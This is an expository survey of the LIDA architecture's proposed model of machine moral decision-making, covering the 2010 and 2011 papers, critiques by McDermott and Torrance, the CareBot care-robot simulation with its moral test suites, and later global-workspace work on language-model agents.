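Some moral decisions require trying out an action in imagination before taking it. Wallach and colleagues give the example of an architect who must design a house for a wooded lot while saving as many trees as possible. The architect has learned routines for placing rooms on an imagined plan and for judging the plan by functional, aesthetic and moral criteria. A LIDA agent would create and judge plans this way in its workspace over many cycles, then choose among them through proposals and objections. An objection might lead only to a small change, such as moving the garage to spare an oak.

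IDA had already built scenarios for a sailor's move, but it judged them by dates and costs, which it could add up. Moral criteria are much harder to specify. Wallach and colleagues acknowledged that LIDA would need attention codelets sensitive to morally relevant information, and that someone still had to design them. They suggested including codelets that respond to the faces and voices of the people the agent's actions affect. An advantage of the approach is that designers could keep adding codelets for further considerations. But the agent can consider only what its codelets detect, and a codelet that detects an angry voice is far easier to imagine than one that detects unfairness to someone who isn't present.

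When the agent selects an action, it also creates an expectation codelet, which checks for differences between the predicted and actual results and brings any it finds to "consciousness". The agent then becomes more or less likely to act the same way in similar situations. Suppose the employee copies Photoshop and expects no trouble, but the company finds out and objects. The mismatch would make copying less likely next time. If nobody finds out, the prediction was right and the agent has nothing to correct. To learn a moral lesson, it would have to have predicted something morally relevant, such as whether the copying would harm anyone. Wallach and colleagues therefore limit their claim about moral development to agents that already include moral considerations in their choices and expectations.

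Harm may also become apparent long after the event. Allen thought a reflective agent should then retrain its quick responses or revise its principles. He compared this with the "ethical adaptor" in Ronald Arkin's design for military robots, which updates a robot's constraints after a violation. Arkin treated the underlying rules, such as the Geneva Conventions, as fixed. Allen wanted an agent that could reconsider its rules, but he called this a very hard problem, and perhaps the point where the project becomes science fiction.

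### Conceded limits and the problem of self-interest

Wallach and colleagues described LIDA as "morally neutral", since an agent built on it could act on strong impulses without considering anyone else's needs. Such an agent would have to learn moral sensitivity through long experience, much as a young person does. They also acknowledged that the model had no theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe and intend. An agent in the employee's position could therefore recall a rule against stealing but could not work out what the company had meant to allow.

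Wallach and colleagues did not know whether the approach would scale up to complex scenarios. Only parts of LIDA were running in 2010, and the moral model had not been demonstrated. The Photoshop argument describes what a LIDA agent would do if someone built one with the necessary memories, feelings and codelets. They said that their ideas for meeting the remaining challenges would at first be "only theories with no proof of concept".

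The computer scientist Drew McDermott doubted that the wider project could succeed. In *What Matters to a Machine?*, McDermott (2011) argued that automating ethical behavior requires "solving all of AI", and that even this might not be enough. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Introduction*, which opens a part of their collection *Machine Ethics*, explain that he saw the typical ethical dilemma as a temptation, in which a person knows what is right but has a selfish reason to do something else. They report that he traced such dilemmas to the peculiar architecture of the human brain, which he thought virtually impossible to automate.

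Anderson and Anderson report the reply that few ethicists would accept this definition. On their account, a person in a typical dilemma has several possible actions and is unsure which is right. Allen made the related point in his interview that the conflict between selfish inclination and duty assumes a psychology that artificial agents may not have.

The Photoshop case is awkward for both replies because it is very close to the kind of temptation McDermott had in mind. The employee wants the program and is looking for a way around a rule. LIDA can represent the two sides, with a pleasant feeling supporting the proposal and shame supporting the objection. McDermott could still argue that nothing is really at stake for the agent when one number exceeds another, and nothing in the 2010 model readily answers that objection.

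His objection has less force against the practical aim. Allen was concerned that machines were already making harmful decisions without a way to take the harm into account, and a machine does not need to feel temptation to do better. An employee could still ask a software assistant with no desire for Photoshop to copy it, and the assistant would need to recognize that doing so might be stealing.

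## Attempts to extend and build the moral model, 2011 to 2026

### The role of consciousness in moral decisions

In their 2011 paper, Wallach and colleagues argued that consciousness serves most moral decisions, and perhaps all of them. They chiefly meant consciousness in the functional sense of broadcasting. They granted that a machine without it can often make moral decisions by applying rules to the information it has. But a machine that works among people also has to notice that a situation raises an ethical question, pick out the information that matters, and look for more if it doesn't have enough. It may also have to work out what people intend, and it has to do all this before the time to act runs out.

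In LIDA, thousands of attention codelets could look for morally relevant features of a situation, and their findings would compete to be broadcast. This is a reasonable account of how a broadcast could help with moral decisions, but a weaker argument that they need one, because LIDA has a broadcast built into every cycle. Another design might combine the same information differently, and the paper does not compare LIDA with an alternative.

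The paper also draws on Wallach's 2005 hypothesis that consciousness and moral decision-making evolved together. Suppose an animal sees a predator too far away to trigger an instinct to fight or flee. If it keeps watching, it may notice that the predator has just eaten, and go back to feeding its young while checking from time to time. Wallach counted this as a moral decision in the sense that the animal has to put a value on unclear information. The example connects sustained attention with judgment under uncertainty, but the same paper defines a moral choice as one influenced by its effects on others, and the animal could make this choice considering only its own safety.

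Wallach and colleagues ended with a bolder proposal, that an agent should count as fully conscious only if it can make moral decisions, though they said they had not argued for this directly. LIDA gives the proposal little support, since an agent that only sorted mail would broadcast its winning coalitions in the same way.

### Torrance's objection

Steve Torrance had already questioned whether a machine of this kind could be a moral agent. His 2008 paper, *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, sets out what he called the organic view. It holds that humanoid robots based on current computing are unlikely to be sentient, that moral agency requires a kind of "empathic rationality" that depends on sentience, and that sentience requires a body that organizes and maintains itself as living things do. On this view, such robots have no moral obligations of their own, and we owe them nothing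 for their own sake. Torrance allowed that the view might be wrong, but wanted people working on machine ethics to take it seriously.

The objection applies to LIDA, where feelings are nodes in a network. An agent could have a node for distress, and codelets that respond to distress in other people's voices, without ever feeling pain. If empathy requires the ability to suffer, adding codelets will not produce it.

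Wallach and colleagues agreed that the organic view deserved serious consideration. They accepted that an agent without pleasure, pain or empathy might handle some kinds of moral problems badly, but denied that every moral problem calls for empathy. They also thought it too early to say what synthetic emotions could achieve. They added that if empathy depends on subjective experience, signs that a machine is sensitive to what others feel might count as evidence that it has such experience. But if only organisms can be moral agents, a machine would never get past "a kind of deductive empathy".

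The reply works well for the practical aim of getting machines to act acceptably, because a robot can keep a patient away from a hot stove without ever having felt pain. The suggestion about evidence is less convincing. With only deductive empathy, a machine could detect a strained voice, infer that the speaker is in pain and fetch help, and it would look sensitive to feelings.

Part of the disagreement is about what a moral agent is. Wallach and his coauthors mainly asked whether a machine could select acceptable actions, while Torrance asked whether it could be a proper subject of moral appraisal. In *The artificial view*, Tollon (2020) traces the organic view to the assumption that only moral patients, the beings to whom we have obligations, can be moral agents. Anyone who rejects that assumption can agree with Torrance that machines feel nothing and still count some of them as moral agents.

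### What Franklin claimed about IDA

Franklin called IDA "conscious" without claiming that it was sentient. In the subtitle of *"Conscious" Software Agents*, he asked whether such agents can be sentient, or already are.

In the last paragraph of his 2003 paper *IDA: A Conscious Artifact?*, Franklin predicted that software agents and robots would become so intelligent and communicative that people would simply assume they were conscious. At that point, he wrote, "The issue of machine consciousness will no longer be relevant." *Franklin quotes* (2009), a set of notes for a university course on theories of consciousness, reproduces part of that paragraph.

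By 2009 Franklin had gone further. The same notes quote a paper in which he and his coauthors suggest that all mammals are subjectively conscious, and ask why artificial systems that process information in much the same way should be different. The notes point out that this argument assumes, contrary to the organic view, that subjective experience depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of.

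Franklin's prediction could come true and Torrance's objection would still stand. In *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, Torrance (2014) develops a realist position that ties a being's moral status closely to its ability to experience satisfaction or suffering. On that position, a robot that felt nothing would not gain moral status just because people generally believed it was conscious.

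### CareBot

In 2015 Tamas Madl and Franklin described CareBot, an attempt to build a small part of a moral agent on LIDA. CareBot is a simulated robot that looks after elderly or disabled patients in a simple two-dimensional world. Their chapter appears in *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems*, whose editor, Trappl, introduces it as "a first attempt" to implement moral decision-making in LIDA.

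Madl and Franklin proposed limiting a robot at four levels rather than implementing a complete ethical theory, because they reasoned that a robot that can do only a few things needs moral guidance about only a few things. Designers can make the robot's body slow and weak. They can leave out unnecessary actions, such as a full swing of the arm, and give the robot feelings that inhibit harmful actions. They can store rules for it to consult when it deliberates. A robot that monitored its own thinking could also, in principle, test its rules against a standard such as Kant's categorical imperative, which permits only rules that everyone could follow. Madl and Franklin considered this last level intractable with the computing power and cognitive models they had.

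CareBot's world contains patients, a kitchen, a power outlet, food, drinks and medication. CareBot fetches things, alerts a caregiver if a patient shows no vital signs, and recharges itself when necessary. It moves at a limited speed and may carry only light objects. Its designers gave it only the knowledge and actions it needs, and its simulated eyes and ears are simple enough not to need advanced image or sound processing.

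In the chapter's main example, CareBot has reached one patient with food when another calls out. One coalition contains the nearby patient and the goal of delivering the food, and a second contains the call and the patient who made it. Madl and Franklin write that the first would "presumably" win, so CareBot would hand over the food. If the call signaled a medical emergency, an emergency detector would give the second coalition a much higher activation, and CareBot would attend to the caller.

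Both outcomes are sensible, and CareBot can reach either in a single cognitive cycle without applying a rule. But the moral judgment is almost entirely in the emergency detector, because someone had to decide what counts as an emergency and how much activation it should produce. A detector that responded mainly to loud cries would give lower priority to a patient too weak to shout than to one waiting for lunch.

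### The diabetic's dessert

Madl and Franklin then suppose that the first patient is diabetic and has asked for a sugary dessert. They propose a feeling node for "concern" that detectors for sugary food would activate. Concern would lead CareBot to contact a caregiver or doctor instead of serving the dessert. The caregiver could then explain the danger to the patient or suggest something else.

As described, the detectors respond to the sugar in the food, so CareBot might call a doctor about every patient's dessert. To stop only when it should, it would have to combine the detection of sugar with the fact that this patient is diabetic. In LIDA, CareBot's long-term memory can hold such facts, including a patient's medication, and bring them into the workspace, but the designers would still have to make concern depend on both the sugar and the diabetes.

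Calling a caregiver also leaves the hardest question to a person, which seems wise for a robot of this kind. If CareBot could not reach anyone, Madl and Franklin would have it deliberate between respecting the patient's wishes by handing over the dessert and protecting the patient's health by asking them to wait until someone came. CareBot could not deliberate this way, though this is the part of the example closest to the 2010 model, with its proposals and objections.

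| Part of the design | Status in the 2015 chapter |
|---|---|
| Limits on speed and load | In the simulation |
| Attention, broadcast and single-cycle choice of action | Running |
| Concern about sugary food | Proposed |
| Top-down rules in long-term memory | Not implemented |
| Imagining the results of an action | Too undeveloped to compare options |
| Volitional decisions | Not implemented in LIDA |
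| Monitoring of its own thinking | Beyond LIDA's software |

Madl and Franklin note that IDA had made volitional decisions. The Navy program could therefore consider a job offer through proposals and objections. Five years after the moral model appeared, the software meant to support it still could not consider a choice about dessert in the same way.

To follow more complex rules such as utilitarianism, Madl and Franklin's agent would imagine each action, estimate how everyone affected would feel, using a theory of mind the group had proposed for LIDA, and compare the totals. Because the calculation grows with the number of people, they would limit how many people the agent considers and how long it takes, and let its learned or built-in feelings decide any case that exceeds the limit. Another difficulty with their plan is that the agent would then rely on its quickest responses in the dilemmas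 that affect the most people.

### Moral tests

The chapter's most practical proposal is to apply test-driven development, a software engineering method, to moral behavior. Programmers using this method write a test for each new feature before they write the feature itself, and rerun all the tests whenever they change the program. Madl and Franklin suggest that developers write several simulated situations for each of a robot's functions and specify which outcomes are acceptable.

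In one of their tests, a person falls near the robot. Acceptable responses include calling for help at once, checking for injuries and vital signs, and calling an ambulance if necessary. The developers might later add an action that sends the robot to recharge when its battery runs low. If the robot then leaves to recharge while the person is on the floor, the test fails, and the developers know they have to restrict the new action.

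Madl and Franklin recommend legal cases and the casebooks of UNESCO's bioethics curriculum as material. The casebooks cover topics such as human dignity and benefit and harm. Developers would not have to agree on an ethical theory first. They would start with a few well-understood behaviors and add or revise constraints as problems appeared.

Testing an agent's behavior has a clear advantage over inspecting its codelets and guessing what they will do together, because a test can catch a bad interaction between two parts that each look harmless. But tests cover only situations that someone thought to include, and someone still has to decide which outcomes are acceptable. In the dessert case, two reasonable developers might write opposite tests for an adult patient who understands the risk and wants the dessert anyway.

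Learning makes LIDA harder to test. Its designers intended it to learn from every broadcast, which could mean several small changes a second, so an agent that passed its tests in the morning might fail them in the afternoon. Madl and Franklin propose running the tests while the agent is in use and turning it off immediately if it fails any of them. That would stop a robot that had learned something dangerous, but it could also leave a patient without help during an emergency. A care robot would need a safer way to fail, such as calling a person before it shut down.

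The chapter gives no results from such a set of tests and does not compare CareBot's choices with human moral judgments. It does describe a standard for such a comparison, the Moral Turing Test, in which an observer compares the behavior of a machine and people without knowing which is which. To pass, the machine must not seem less moral than the people do on average. Madl and Franklin knew of no artificial moral agent that came close to passing the full test.

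### After CareBot

The Cognitive Computing Research Group's publication list, which runs to 2023, includes four titles that refer to morality, ethics or artificial moral agents: the group's chapter for *Moral Machines*, the 2010 and 2011 papers, and the CareBot chapter. Later titles are about memory, learning, motivation, the self and bodily skill. Some of that work could be useful to a moral agent, and a paper may cover more than its title indicates, but the list includes no obvious successor to CareBot.

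The idea of moral tests also appears outside Memphis. Schellinck and Esfandiari, at Carleton University in Ottawa, presented a design system for artificial moral agents that combines cognitive modeling with test-driven development. They argued that a machine acting in society without its creator's supervision would need the same capacity for dealing with others that people have.

Researchers remained interested in the workspace itself, largely for reasons unrelated to morality. Nakanishi, Baba and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure*, argued that repeated selection and broadcasting would help robots cope with a changing world. In one example, a robot exploring a room by the shortest route keeps bumping into people. The broadcast shares this problem with all the robot's modules, so a module that detects people can help plan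 the route. They also suggested that a memory of past broadcasts would let the robot skip steps it had already gone through. These hypotheses concern flexibility and speed, and a robot that avoids people because collisions slow it down has not taken their interests into account.

### Competition and broadcast in language-model agents

Some agents built on large language models use a similar competition. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes an agent that uses outside software tools to carry out tasks such as customer refunds. Several small monitors run in parallel and give each signal a priority score. The system broadcasts the highest-scoring signal to an orchestrator, which decides what to do next. If a tool fails, an algorithm finds the cheapest remaining route to the goal, and the agent consults the language model only when no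 route is left.

The monitors resemble attention codelets, and the highest score wins much as the most active coalition does in LIDA. Bholani wanted the system to save money and recover from failures. In 19 scenarios, it was as accurate as a standard method that consults the language model at every step, but it needed only 9 calls to the model instead of 123.

This kind of competition selects whatever has the highest score, so a moral concern gets attention first only if the designers have scored it above everything else that may be happening at the time. One of Bholani's examples illustrates this limit. A customer asks for a $15,000 refund. A risk detector scores the request at 0.95, ahead of the 0.90 from the monitor that identifies what the customer wants, so the system escalates the request instead of paying. In another version, the payment service is also down. The monitor for broken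 tools scores 0.99 and wins, so the system starts looking for another way to pay.

### Testing whether a workspace is used

A system may have a workspace without using it as global workspace theory describes, and *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) introduced a way to check. The theory requires a module to combine the broadcast with its own knowledge, but a module can also give the right answer by passing on one that another module has already worked out. Switching the broadcast off cannot distinguish these cases, because it makes the answers worse in both.

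He and Wu built a small language model with 6.9 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its modules can communicate only through a workspace. One module reads who is holding each object and another reads where each person is, so the model has to combine the two to answer "Where is the football?"

Suppose that Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu run the model on the first story but replace the first module's message with the one it sent in the second. There are three possible results:

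- If the second module ignores the message, the model answers "room".
- If the message already contains the second story's answer and the module passes it on, the model answers "kitchen".
- If the message names Bill and the module looks him up in its own records, the model answers "hospital".

Across four trained versions of the model, 97 percent of the answers matched the third result, compared with 0.4 percent when He and Wu left the message unchanged. The broadcast message worked by changing what the second module looked up in memory. When they restored the module's original memory queries but kept the new message, the original answer came back in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.

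Not all other models with workspaces behaved this way. One hardly used its broadcast. Two others differed only in their training data, but one passed on finished answers while the other combined information. These two looked the same when He and Wu measured accuracy, switched the workspace off, or ran a standard message swap, in which passing on an answer and combining information produce the same words. So the fact that a model has a workspace, or even depends on it, does not show that the model uses it as the theory says.

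This is much stronger evidence about a broadcast than anything published on IDA or CareBot, but the questions are about the locations of people and objects, and none requires a moral decision. Suppose one module of a care robot stored who had asked for dessert and another stored each patient's medical needs. He and Wu's method could help establish whether the second module looked up the right patient after the broadcast. The robot could pass that test and still serve the dessert to a diabetic, because the test does not assess what the robot should do with the information.
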